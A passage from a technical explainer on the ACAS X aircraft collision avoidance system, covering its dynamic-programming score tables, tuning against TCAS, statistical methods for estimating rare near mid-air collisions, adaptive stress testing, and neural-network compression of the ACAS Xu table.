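| Same band as the intruder | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| One band above | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Two bands above | 0 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

An aircraft two bands above the intruder with 2 seconds left has a 25 per cent chance of dropping to one band above, where the best action carries a penalty of 0.10, and is otherwise safe. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, compared with 0.10 for climbing immediately, so the system should wait. If the aircraft is in the same band as the intruder, it should climb at once.

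The general rule, for a state s and an action a, is

J(s) = the smallest value, over all actions a, of c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and J(s′) is the expected cost from s′ onward if every later choice is the best one. The sum runs over all possible next states. The computer stores the result for every action, not just the best one, in the *score table*.

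Altitude and speed vary continuously, so the method needs a grid. The simplified problem had 21 grid values for each of the first four variables and 11 for the advisory, for a total of about 2.14 million states (21⁴ × 11). A desktop computer solved it in seconds. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the table for the early ACAS X of 2012 took about ten minutes to compute and was about 300 megabytes in size.

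Some of the resulting behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table sometimes delays the alert, because an early advisory might have to be reversed and it may be clearer a few seconds later which aircraft will end up higher. In the simplified problem, the table also issues no advisory in the last 5 seconds, even when a collision is likely. The simulated pilot always takes 5 seconds to react, so an alert that late would add a penalty without preventing the collision.

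The 2010 report proves that no other set of choices with the same alert rate as the optimal one can have a lower collision rate. But the proof applies only if the model of aircraft motion is right and the grid is fine enough. Even in the simplified problem, the grid was too coarse in places. At the lowest level of random motion, the table's collision rate never fell below 0.6 per cent, while some simpler methods reached zero by alerting more.

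### Choosing an advisory when the state is uncertain

In flight, the system looks up the current state once a second and picks the action with the lowest cost. In one of Castle's examples, the cost is 0.8 for no alert and 0.1 for levelling off, so the system tells the pilot to level off.

But the sensors never give the state exactly. TCAS makes a single best estimate and acts on it. ACAS X keeps a set of possible states, each weighted by its probability, and chooses the action with the lowest weighted sum:

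cost of action a = Σ b(s) × J(s, a)

where b(s) is the weight of state s. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the intruder will pass well clear, in which case no alert costs 0.02 and a climb costs 0.10. There is a 40 per cent chance that it is on a collision course, in which case no alert costs 0.50 and a climb costs 0.15. A system that considered only the likelier state would not alert. The weighted sums are 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.212 for no alert and 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12 for a climb, so ACAS X would advise a climb.

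This rule is an approximation because it treats the uncertainty as if it would vanish a second later. It can work badly in problems where some actions are useful mainly for the information they provide. Collision avoidance isn't one of those problems, because climbing or descending hardly changes how well the sensors can locate the intruder.

### The first test against TCAS

The 2010 report also includes a test of the simplified table in CASSATT, the laboratory's simulator, on 500,000 encounters from the correlated model. In each encounter, the intruder had a transponder but no collision avoidance system.

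| | TCAS 7.1 | Optimised table |
|---|---|---|
| P(NMAC), against 0.00311 with no system | 0.000172 | 0.000424 |
| Risk ratio | 0.0554 | 0.136 |
| Unresolved part | 0.0289 | 0.0919 |
| Induced part | 0.0264 | 0.0443 |
| Alert rate | 51.1% | 13.1% |

The table alerted about a quarter as often as TCAS but left about two and a half times as much collision risk. Part of that gap came from the penalty for alerting, which Kochenderfer and colleagues had arbitrarily set at 0.1. A lower penalty would have led to more alerts and fewer collisions.

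The table also had limitations that no choice of penalties could remove. It was computed for aircraft that meet head-on, but the simulated aircraft could turn and pass at a distance. It treated the tracker's estimates as exact and could not change an advisory after issuing it. In one encounter, the table advised the ownship to descend, a climbing intruder then levelled off, and an NMAC occurred because the advisory could not change. TCAS also began with a descent, but it strengthened the advisory in time for the ownship to pass safely below.

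Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) removed these limitations in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. The new version could strengthen and reverse advisories, allowed for sensor noise, and covered horizontal motion. A single grid for all three dimensions would have been very large, so they solved two smaller problems, one for vertical motion, which advisories can control, and one for horizontal motion, which they cannot. In millions of simulated encounters, the new version had a lower risk and a lower alert rate than TCAS.

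### The tuning loop

Once the computer chooses the advisories, engineers can change the system's behaviour only by changing the model or the costs. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of changes in the fifteen months of preparation for a flight test of ACAS Xa in August 2013. In each round, the team adjusted the costs, recomputed the table and simulated the same encounters with ACAS X and TCAS. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. Where it fell short, the team looked for the cost responsible or added a new one.

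The developers measured risk on millions of encounters generated from the US correlated model. To evaluate alerts, they mostly used more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory, recorded around 21 busy US terminal areas. They also inspected hundreds of encounters one by one.

The first table was much safer than TCAS but reversed its advisories nearly five times as often, which would have made it unpleasant to fly with. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and ruled out a second one by making its penalty infinite. The ninth version reversed its advisories about two thirds less often than TCAS.

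The first three versions also alerted less often than TCAS overall but issued more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight more than an instruction to level off. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the present one. Milder advisories then replaced many of the climbs and descents. Pilots dislike altitude crossings because they have to fly towards the other aircraft's level. The first version produced 54 per cent more of these crossings than TCAS, and the ninth produced 53 per cent fewer.

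ACAS X did worse than TCAS on only one measure in the team's final summary. It strengthened its advisories 6 per cent more often, because it tends to start with a mild advisory and strengthen it if necessary. TCAS more often starts with a strong advisory and weakens it later. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

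The final risk ratio was 0.0148, compared with 0.0360 for TCAS. The induced part of the risk fell from 0.0162 to 0.0081 and the unresolved part from 0.0190 to 0.0067. The paper gives the reduction in alerts as 59 per cent in its summary and 50 per cent in its discussion. Both figures may overstate the reduction, since the recordings leave out all the flights in which TCAS issued no advisory but ACAS X might have.

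### How the results changed from 2010 to 2015

Of the early results compared here, the 2012 figures come from the ACAS X programme paper by Kochenderfer and colleagues and were obtained after six rounds of tuning. The 2015 figures come from Londner's *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories* (2015) and are for an intruder with no collision avoidance system.

| Study | Risk ratio, TCAS | Risk ratio, new system | New system ÷ TCAS |
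|---|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2010 | 0.0554 | 0.136 | 2.45 |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | 0.0896 | 0.0480 | 0.54 |
| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | 0.0360 | 0.0148 | 0.41 |
| Londner, 2015 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.47 |

The simulated conditions differed between these studies, so the ratio for TCAS varies threefold. The fall in the new system's ratio from 0.136 to 0.014 therefore does not by itself measure progress. The last column is more informative because both systems faced the same encounters within each study. From 2012 on, ACAS X left roughly half the risk that TCAS did.

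The twelfth version, in 2014, fits this pattern. Rosenkrans reports that when ACAS X combined several sources of tracking data, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 40 to 60 per cent of the TCAS figure, and ACAS X issued 30 to 40 per cent fewer alerts. Castle told the same audience that ACAS X might be 10 to 20 times better at avoiding near mid-air collisions, but his figures imply a factor of about two.

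### Can a system pass a test it was tuned on?

An optimised system is likely to do well in a simulation that resembles the model it was optimised for. TCAS lacks this advantage, so the comparison could favour ACAS X without showing that it would do better in real traffic.

The computer optimises the table for a fairly simple model in which aircraft accelerate at random, whereas the testers simulate encounters from a much more detailed model built from radar data. But the team adjusted the costs nine times, each time after seeing the test results, so some of the improvement could be a fit to the particular encounters in the test.

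The early ACAS X gave extra alerts on approaches to parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced these alerts to the optimisation model, which left out such approaches because they are rarely dangerous. The programme responded with a separate version, ACAS Xo, which uses a special table for an aircraft that the pilot selects and the normal table for all other traffic.

The assumption about how pilots respond was another weak point. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that a table optimised for a pilot who always responds in the same way can become less safe when real pilots respond differently, and the recordings around Boston had shown how often they do. Later tables were therefore optimised for a range of response delays and strengths.

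Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested for this kind of dependence directly. They kept a table fixed and changed the simulation it was tested in, then kept the simulation fixed and changed the model used to compute the table. They also tested the table on encounter models with a different structure, and tried a form of dynamic programming that makes the result less sensitive to errors in the model. The tuning team added a European encounter model and the recorded encounters, and the programme tested ACAS X on the old TCAS stress tests, which consist of unlikely but difficult encounters. These checks are sensible, but the tuning team reviewed the results from its encounter models and recordings after every round, so by the ninth round those models and recordings were no longer fresh tests.

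Londner's study is stronger evidence because the encounter model did not include the intruder's behaviour. The intruder, an unmanned aircraft, ignored its own advisories to turn and abruptly changed its vertical rate by up to 1,500 feet per minute, towards the path the other aircraft was about to take. The risk rose with the size of the change for both systems, but more steeply for TCAS. ACAS Xa had the lower risk in every combination of settings, and even its worst result was better than TCAS's result against an ordinary intruder. The encounters still came from the US correlated model, so the study provides little evidence about other kinds of traffic. Later validation of ACAS Xa used more varied pilots and sensors.

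### The horizontal table of ACAS Xu

To advise turns, ACAS Xu needs a second, much larger table. With climbs and descents, it is often enough to know when the aircraft will pass. With turns, the system also has to know where the intruder is and which way it is heading. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list seven state variables:

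- ρ, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's heading
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- a_prev, the previous advisory

The five possible outputs are clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The table stores scores instead of costs, so the best advisory is the one with the highest value. With Q(s, a) for the score of advisory a in state s, the system chooses the advisory that maximises

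Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

The table is large because each new variable multiplies the number of grid points. Dynamic programming produces a table that takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Developers first shrank it by a factor of 180 by removing grid points in regions where the scores change smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up 2.4 gigabytes at the usual 4 bytes per number.

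A modern computer can easily hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted ACAS Xu to run on older equipment. Such equipment has no formal limit, but Julian and colleagues considered anything under 120 megabytes small enough. The table was about 20 times too large. Earlier work on ACAS Xa had shown that 2 bytes per number were enough, but this would only halve the size. Storing identical blocks of scores only once had worked for the ACAS Xa tables but could not shrink this one enough. Exploiting the table's symmetry harmed performance before it saved enough space. The neural networks were meant to solve this problem.

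### Between the grid points

A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point. The 2010 study averaged the values at the surrounding points, giving more weight to the closer ones. The ACAS Xu table uses *nearest-neighbour* lookup, which takes the scores of the closest grid point.

Suppose two neighbouring grid points are at distances of 5,000 and 6,000 feet, and the best advisory is strong left at the first and COC at the second. The advisory is then strong left for an intruder at 5,490 feet and COC for one at 5,510 feet, although the two situations are almost identical. The weighted sum softens such jumps when the possible states lie on both sides of the boundary, but does not remove them.

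This matters for compression because a smooth function can match the table at every grid point and still give different advisories between those points. The differences may even be improvements, since the jumps come from the lookup method and not from the traffic. Simulation can settle whether they are, because simulated aircraft fly through the states between grid points, which a count of errors at the grid points leaves out.

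### Costs added in flight

The software also adjusts the stored scores during the flight, before it chooses an advisory, by applying *online costs*. Some of these account for facts outside the table's state variables. Castle's example is the altitude below which the system must not issue advisories. Others let designers tune the system without recomputing the table.

When the previous advisory was a strong turn, one online cost in ACAS Xu lowers the scores of COC and the weak turns so that the system doesn't end the strong turn too early. Otherwise, the system might have to alert again a few seconds later, which is called a split advisory, or even issue a reversal.

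Online costs make compression harder because the gaps between scores determine whether a cost changes the advisory. Suppose the previous advisory was strong left, and the table gives COC a score of −1.0 and strong left a score of −1.2. An online cost of 0.5 lowers COC to −1.5, so the system continues the turn. Now suppose a compressed version gives COC −0.8 and strong left −1.6. COC still has the highest raw score, so an open-loop check of the raw scores would count this as correct. But the same online cost lowers COC only to −1.3, which is still the highest score, so the system ends the turn.

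## How many simulated encounters are enough, and ways to need fewer

NMACs are rare even in simulation. One sample of 100,000 encounters may contain fifteen NMACs, and another sample of the same size from the same model may contain ten or twenty. A difference of five NMACs between a table and its compressed version may therefore be due to chance alone.

### The error of an estimated probability

Let p be the true probability that an encounter ends in an NMAC, and let N be the number of encounters, drawn in their natural proportions. Score each encounter 1 if it ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise. The mean score is p, and the variance of a single score is its average squared distance from that mean:

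p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The estimate of P(NMAC) is the average of N independent scores, so its variance is p(1 − p) ÷ N. The standard error is the square root of this variance. Because p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, which leaves

standard error ≈ √(p ÷ N)

About 95 per cent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. For p = 0.00015 the formula gives:

| Encounters | Expected NMACs | Standard error | Error relative to p | Range of 95% of estimates |
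|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15 | 0.000039 | 26% | 0.00007 to 0.00023 |
| 1.5 million | 225 | 0.000010 | 6.7% | 0.00013 to 0.00017 |
| 10 million | 1,500 | 0.0000039 | 2.6% | 0.000142 to 0.000158 |

The last two rows use the numbers of encounters in the 2016 and 2018 tests of the neural networks.

The relative error is 1 ÷ √(Np), where Np is the expected number of NMACs, so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 NMACs. Katz and colleagues note that if P(NMAC) were one in a billion, testers would have to simulate billions of encounters. For a 10 per cent error they would need 100 billion, which would have taken 40 years at Lincoln Laboratory's 2007 simulation speed.

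If N simulated encounters produce no NMAC, that is good evidence only that p is below about 3 ÷ N. If p were 3 ÷ N, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5 per cent. For 100,000 encounters, the limit is about 0.00003.

The standard error measures only the error from random sampling. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) quotes FAA comparisons of an ACAS Xa prototype with TCAS 7.1 on three sets of encounters. The prototype's P(NMAC) was lower by about 20 per cent on 5,956,128 encounters from the correlated model, by 17 per cent on a second set of 75,173,906, and by 54 per cent on a third set of 100,000. If each set was a plain random sample, the standard errors of these reductions are at most about 3.3, 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the gap between 17 and 54 per cent. The sets contain different kinds of encounters (in the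 smallest, 4 per cent ended in an NMAC even with TCAS), so drawing more encounters from any one set would not close the gap.

### Running two systems on the same encounters

A risk ratio has two sources of error, because it divides one estimate by another. Let n₁ be the number of NMACs with the system and n₀ the number without it. If the two runs used different encounters, the relative standard error of the ratio would be roughly

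√(1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₀)

In the earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 encounters, which had 6 NMACs with the system and 40 without it, this comes to 44 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the count of 6, so extra runs without the system would hardly help.

If both runs use the same encounters, part of the error cancels, because an unlucky draw of dangerous encounters raises both counts. With b prevented and c induced NMACs, the relative error becomes

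√((b + c) ÷ (n₁ × n₀))

The example had 35 prevented and 1 induced, which gives a relative standard error of √(36 ÷ 240), or 39 per cent. The risk ratio of 0.15 therefore has a standard error of about 0.06. Pairing helps only a little here because the system changed the outcome of almost every dangerous encounter.

Using the same encounters for both systems helps much more when the systems are similar, as a table and its compressed version should be. Suppose a tester runs both on the same 1.5 million encounters. Both fail in 210 of them, only the table fails in 15, and only the network fails in 35, so the table fails 225 times and the network 245. With separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(225 + 245), or about 22 NMACs, so a difference of 20 could easily be due to chance.

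The paired test excludes the 210 shared failures and all the encounters that both systems resolve, and uses only the 50 with different outcomes. If the systems were equally safe, each of the 50 would be equally likely to go against either one. The standard error of the difference would be √50, or about 7, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would occur less than one time in a hundred. The same simulations that seemed to show no difference are now fairly strong evidence that the network is worse, by 20 NMACs in 1.5 million encounters.

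For this to work, the simulator must give both systems the same random numbers as well as the same starting positions. Otherwise a difference in sensor noise could change the outcome, and the tester would attribute the change to the systems themselves.

### Drawing dangerous encounters more often

A plain simulation wastes most of its computing. The vast majority of sampled encounters have large miss distances and are unlikely to end in an NMAC, as Kochenderfer (2008) points out in the report on the correlated encounter model. *Importance sampling* draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur in traffic, then weights every encounter to correct for the oversampling. Lincoln Laboratory did this in its test of TCAS 7.1.

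If f(x) is the probability of encounter x in the encounter model and g(x) is its probability in the new distribution, its weight is w = f(x) ÷ g(x), and

P(NMAC) ≈ (1 ÷ N) × the sum of w over all encounters that end in an NMAC

The estimate is right on average, provided that g(x) is above zero for every encounter that could end in an NMAC.

Suppose the aircraft would pass within 0.1 nautical miles of each other horizontally in 1 per cent of encounters. Suppose also that 1.5 per cent of these close encounters end in an NMAC despite the system, and that no other encounters do. P(NMAC) is then 0.01 × 0.015 = 0.00015, as in the table above. A tester draws 100,000 encounters, half of them close, and gives each close encounter a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. The 50,000 close encounters produce about 750 NMACs, so the estimate of P(NMAC) is still 750 × 0.02 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00015. Its relative error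 is 3.6 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for plain sampling of 100,000 encounters. Plain sampling would need about 5 million encounters to match it.

Which encounters to oversample depends on the system. Horizontal miss distance is a sensible guide for a system that advises only climbs and descents, because its advisories hardly change that distance. ACAS Xu can also advise turns, and a turn can bring together two aircraft that would have passed a mile apart. A tester who rarely samples such encounters may miss much of the induced risk.

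In an extreme case, the tester uses 99.9 per cent of the draws for close encounters and leaves only 100 for everything else. Each of those 100 has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990. Usually none of them ends in an NMAC, so the estimate leaves out their risk. If one does, it adds 0.0099 to the estimate, 66 times as much as all the close encounters together.

The *effective sample size* is a warning sign of this problem. For a set of weighted NMACs it is

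n_eff = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

and the relative error is about 1 ÷ √n_eff. The 750 NMACs with equal weights count as 750. In the extreme case there are about 1,500 NMACs with weights of 0.01 and one with a weight of 990, and together they count as one. But a high n_eff isn't proof that all is well, since the formula can't include a heavy NMAC that never came up. Importance sampling can go worse still. Reijsbergen, in a thesis on simulating highly reliable systems, warns that a badly chosen distribution can give an estimate with infinite variance, in which case the calculated standard error is meaningless.

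The other half of the safety case is the alert rate, which depends mostly on ordinary encounters. When dangerous encounters are oversampled as in the half-and-half example, the effective sample size over all 100,000 encounters is about 51,000, so the estimated alert rate would be less precise than with plain sampling.

### Learning where to sample

The ideal distribution would contain only encounters that end in an NMAC, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal P(NMAC), so a single draw would give the exact probability. But a tester would already need to know P(NMAC) to write down that distribution.

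The *cross-entropy method* approaches the ideal by trial. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as an adaptive form of importance sampling. From a family of distributions that are easy to sample, it picks the one closest to the ideal distribution g*, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ g*(x) × log(g*(x) ÷ g(x))

D is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if g gives little probability to encounters that are common in g*. The program works in rounds:

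1. It draws a batch of encounters from the encounter model and simulates them.
2. It sorts them by how close the aircraft came and keeps, say, the closest 10 per cent. The first batch may contain no NMACs at all, so near misses have to stand in for them.
3. It fits a new distribution to the encounters it kept, counting each by its weight f(x) ÷ g(x).
4. It draws the next batch from the new distribution and repeats the process, until the encounters it keeps are all NMACs.
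5. It draws a last batch and uses the weighted NMACs to estimate the probability.

If the distribution is a table of bins, like those in the encounter model, we fit it by counting the closest encounters in each bin. Suppose a bin has a natural probability of 1 per cent, but 80 of the 1,000 closest encounters in the first batch fall in it. Its new probability is 8 per cent, and each encounter drawn from it in the next round has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.08 = 0.125.

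Kim and Kochenderfer applied the method to aircraft collision risk in 2016. Lee and colleagues cite this study among several that used such sampling to find rare events faster than plain simulation. They say the sampling's main limitation is that it does not use the fact that an encounter unfolds second by second.

The estimate can also become unreliable when there are many random draws, because a few weights come to dominate. Chan and Kroese report this problem in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* and propose a variant of the method to avoid it. An encounter from the correlated model has 49 steps, with two rates to draw at each step for each of the two aircraft, so it takes 196 draws. If a tester tilted every draw so that it multiplied the weight by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, 100,000 encounters would have an effective sample size of about 46. It is safer to tilt only a few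 variables, such as the miss distances.

Another way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to split the event into a chain of less rare ones. Thipphavong did this in *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept* for a ground-based system that NASA had proposed for keeping aircraft apart. For example, one simulation estimated how often the system could not locate an aircraft. The next started only from those cases and estimated how often TCAS and the pilots' eyesight then failed too. Multiplying the two estimates gives the probability that all three fail. Nine such simulations took 39 minutes and gave an NMAC probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 15.7 hours and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ for ten billion plain trials.

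Chance, rather than the shortcut, could account for the whole gap of 11 per cent, because the plain trials produced only 262 NMACs and so have a standard error of 6 per cent themselves. The bigger limitation is that the model consisted mostly of component failures and assumed that an instruction from the ground always worked once it had reached the aircraft. A test of ACAS X can't assume that, because its purpose is to find out whether the advisory works.

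Newer methods build a statistical model that approximates the simulator but takes less computation to run, and use it to predict where failures occur. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a neural network that detects runways. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines a similar model with importance sampling, and tests it on a car braking behind another car and on a quadrotor drone. In one test, the estimate settled near the true failure probability of 0.00845, known from 100 million plain simulations, sooner than plain sampling did. In the quadrotor test, some failures fell outside the region that the model marked as dangerous, so the sampling has to extend beyond that region.

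Neither work tested an aircraft collision avoidance system. A tutorial at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, used two aircraft on a collision course, but only as a teaching example of how to find rare failures and estimate their probability.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

An overview by the Stanford AI Lab separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. *Adaptive stress testing*, a method for the second task, treats the simulator's random choices as moves in a game, and a program searches for the most likely sequence of moves that leads to an NMAC.

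The condition about likelihood is essential. If the program could choose any manoeuvres it liked, it could make one aircraft dive into the other at the last second, which no system can prevent and no pilot would do. The program therefore receives this reward:

- R, a constant of zero or more, if the encounter ends in an NMAC
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest
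- at every second before the end, the logarithm of the probability density of the random choice made in that second

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a higher total means a more likely flight. If R is far enough above −d, the program first searches for an NMAC and then for a more likely one. Until the program finds an NMAC, the distance d guides the search, because a miss by 300 feet scores higher than a miss by 3,000.

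Lee and colleagues were on the team that validated ACAS X. The FAA gave them the prototypes as compiled software whose internal state they could not read. Their program therefore controlled only the seeds of the random number generator, the integers that determine the simulator's random choices. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same flight, so the program could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

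It chose the seeds by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried. In each iteration it starts the encounter afresh and follows the seed with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln n ÷ nₓ)

where Q is the average reward after that seed, n is the number of visits to this point, nₓ is how often the program chose the seed there, and c is a constant. The square root favours seeds that the program has seldom tried. It adds a new random seed whenever a point has fewer than 0.5 × n^0.85 of them, which allows about 320 after 2,000 visits. Without this limit it would try a new seed every time and learn nothing about the old ones. Once it leaves the recorded branches, it finishes the encounter with random seeds, then uses the reward to update every Q along the way.

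### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues took 100 starting situations from the correlated model, put the same ACAS Xa prototype on both aircraft, and searched each situation for 2,000 iterations. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every advisory, with a delay of 5 seconds for the first and 3 seconds for later changes. Only the pilots' own manoeuvres were random. The search found an NMAC in 18 of the 100 situations, while plain simulation found none with the same computing time on the same laptop.

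In several of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilot had begun to respond. One aircraft then started its climb from below the other, and the reversal came too late. In others, a pilot turned very sharply, flew against the advisory during the response delay, or suddenly dived or climbed toward an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Most of the NMACs happened only because several such causes combined.

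A search with three aircraft found NMACs in 25 of 100 situations and revealed a real design problem. ACAS X and TCAS coordinate aircraft in pairs, using messages that settle which of the two may climb. In some encounters, each of the three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three were then told to fly at the same vertical rate, and they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the fault and were working on it for both systems.

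None of these numbers measures how often NMACs occur. The 18 per cent is about a thousand times the P(NMAC) of 0.000174 that a later prototype had on encounters from the correlated model, because the program was deliberately searching for NMACs. The density that the simulator reports for each flight, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude crossing, can be used to compare flights but isn't the probability of an NMAC, which would have to include all the other flights that end in one. A failed search doesn't prove safety either, because when the program found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no NMAC was possible or the search had missed it.

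### Failures in one system but not the other

*Differential adaptive stress testing* runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with the system under test and the other with a baseline. The reward is

(R or −d₁) − (R or −d₂) + the logarithms of the probability densities in both simulators

where each bracket is R after an NMAC and minus the miss distance otherwise. The program scores highest when the system under test has an NMAC and the baseline keeps the aircraft far apart.

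Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for NMACs that a newer ACAS Xa prototype allowed and TCAS 7.1 prevented, and kept the ten best flights from each. Of these 27,000 flights, 28 had such an NMAC, from 10 of the situations. In some of them, TCAS had alerted earlier. ACAS X waits longer to avoid unnecessary alerts, which left an aircraft climbing at more than 80 feet per second too little time to level off.

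With the roles reversed, the search found 39 flights from 22 situations in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. In one, TCAS told the aircraft to cross in altitude, then reversed the advisories just before the aircraft crossed, which brought them back together. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the count is 39 per cent higher for TCAS, in line with ordinary simulations. This is weak support because flights from the same situation are near copies of each other, and the counts depend on how well the search happened to work. The method is valuable because engineers can use the individual encounters to see where a new version has become worse.

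The same search would work for comparing a neural network with the table it replaces, because both take the same inputs and give the same kinds of advisory, and the search doesn't need access to their internals. It would look directly for likely encounters in which the compression causes an NMAC. Katz and colleagues list later uses of adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models, but no comparison of a network with its table, and nobody seems to have published one.

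## The first neural network compression, tested on 1.5 million encounters in 2016

The horizontal table of ACAS Xu was about 20 times too large for the avionics its developers had in mind. In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues from Stanford, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tried two ways of shrinking it. Their paper, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compares a method that removes repetition from the table with a neural network that approximates it. The team ran the original table and each compressed version through more than 1.5 million simulated encounters.

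### Origami compression

The first method, *origami compression*, stores similar parts of the table only once. It begins by cutting the table into 25 subtables, one for each pair of previous advisory and new advisory. Each subtable holds the scores of one advisory for every combination of the other six variables.

Two subtables may have the same pattern at different levels. To find such matches, the program finds the lowest score over all values of τ (the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation) for each combination of distance, angles and speeds, and subtracts it from every score for that combination. Suppose one subtable has scores of −10, −6 and −1 at three values of τ, and another has −14, −10 and −5. After the subtraction, both contain 0, 4 and 9. The program can store that pattern once and keep the two offsets, −10 and −14, separately.

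Real subtables rarely match exactly, so the researchers chose how much difference to tolerate. They define the distance between subtables i and j as

d = σ ÷ ((rᵢ + rⱼ) ÷ 2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the absolute differences between their entries, and r is the highest entry of a subtable minus its lowest. If d is below the tolerance, the program can put the two in one group, which shares a single stored subtable.

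The program also compares subtables with each other's mirror images. An intruder ahead on the left and flying right mirrors one ahead on the right and flying left, so the scores for a left turn in one case should resemble those for a right turn in the other.

With tolerances of 0.0003, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.03, the 25 subtables shrank to 15, 8, 7 and 1. The compressed tables took up 813, 493, 447 and 173 megabytes. These sizes fit a sum of about 46 megabytes per shared subtable plus 127 for the offsets. The offsets alone exceed the target of 120 megabytes, so even reducing the tables to a single shared subtable could not meet it.

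In the most extreme version, τ also lost most of its influence on the advisories. All five advisories shared one subtable, apart from mirroring, so which one scored highest depended mainly on their offsets, which do not vary with τ. In a head-on encounter, this version gave the same advisories with 60 seconds left before the aircraft lost vertical separation as with none left. It would order turns away from intruders that were not yet a threat.

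### Replacing the table with a formula

A neural network calculates the scores instead of looking them up. It passes the seven state variables through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The final layer has five units, one for each advisory's score, and leaves negative totals as they are.

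The aircraft has to store only the weights and constants. Julian and colleagues aimed for about 600,000 of them, a thousandth of the 600 million numbers in the table. At 4 bytes each, they take up 2.4 megabytes. The researchers tried three to seven *hidden layers*, the layers between the inputs and the final scores, and chose six because a seventh brought little improvement.

Training started from random weights. The program ran batches of 65,536 table states through the network, compared its scores with the table's, and adjusted every weight slightly after each batch to reduce the error. It went through the whole table 1,200 times, which took four days on four graphics processors. The researchers wanted the network to memorise the table, whereas developers normally hold back some data to check that a network has not just memorised the rest. It was uncertain how the network would behave between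 the grid points.

Simpler methods did much worse than the large network, which had a root mean squared error of 0.923. In a 2018 follow-up, Julian and colleagues report that linear regression, which gives each variable a fixed weight, had an error of 17.9, about as bad as guessing the average score every time. They also tried decision trees, which sort the states by a series of yes-or-no thresholds. Trees of up to 100 megabytes had errors above 3.0, and their best advisory differed from the table's in more than 6 per cent of states.

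### The asymmetric loss

The *loss* is the number that training is meant to reduce. It is usually the squared error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates of a score equally. This works poorly for ACAS Xu because in many states the two best advisories have almost the same score, and a small error in the wrong direction swaps their order.

Suppose the table gives clear of conflict (COC) a score of −1.0 and weak left −1.2, and the other three advisories are far behind. Two networks each miss both scores by 0.15:

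| | COC | Weak left | Choice | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −1.00 | −1.20 | COC | | |
| Network A | −1.15 | −1.05 | Weak left | 0.045 | 0.5625 |
| Network B | −0.85 | −1.35 | COC | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The squared error is the same for both, although only network A changes the advisory. The researchers therefore used an *asymmetric loss*, which multiplies the squared error when it could change the choice. The notation below follows *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), a later paper that uses the same kind of loss. With e for the network's score minus the table's score, the loss for one advisory is e² multiplied by

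- 4c, if it is the best advisory and e is negative
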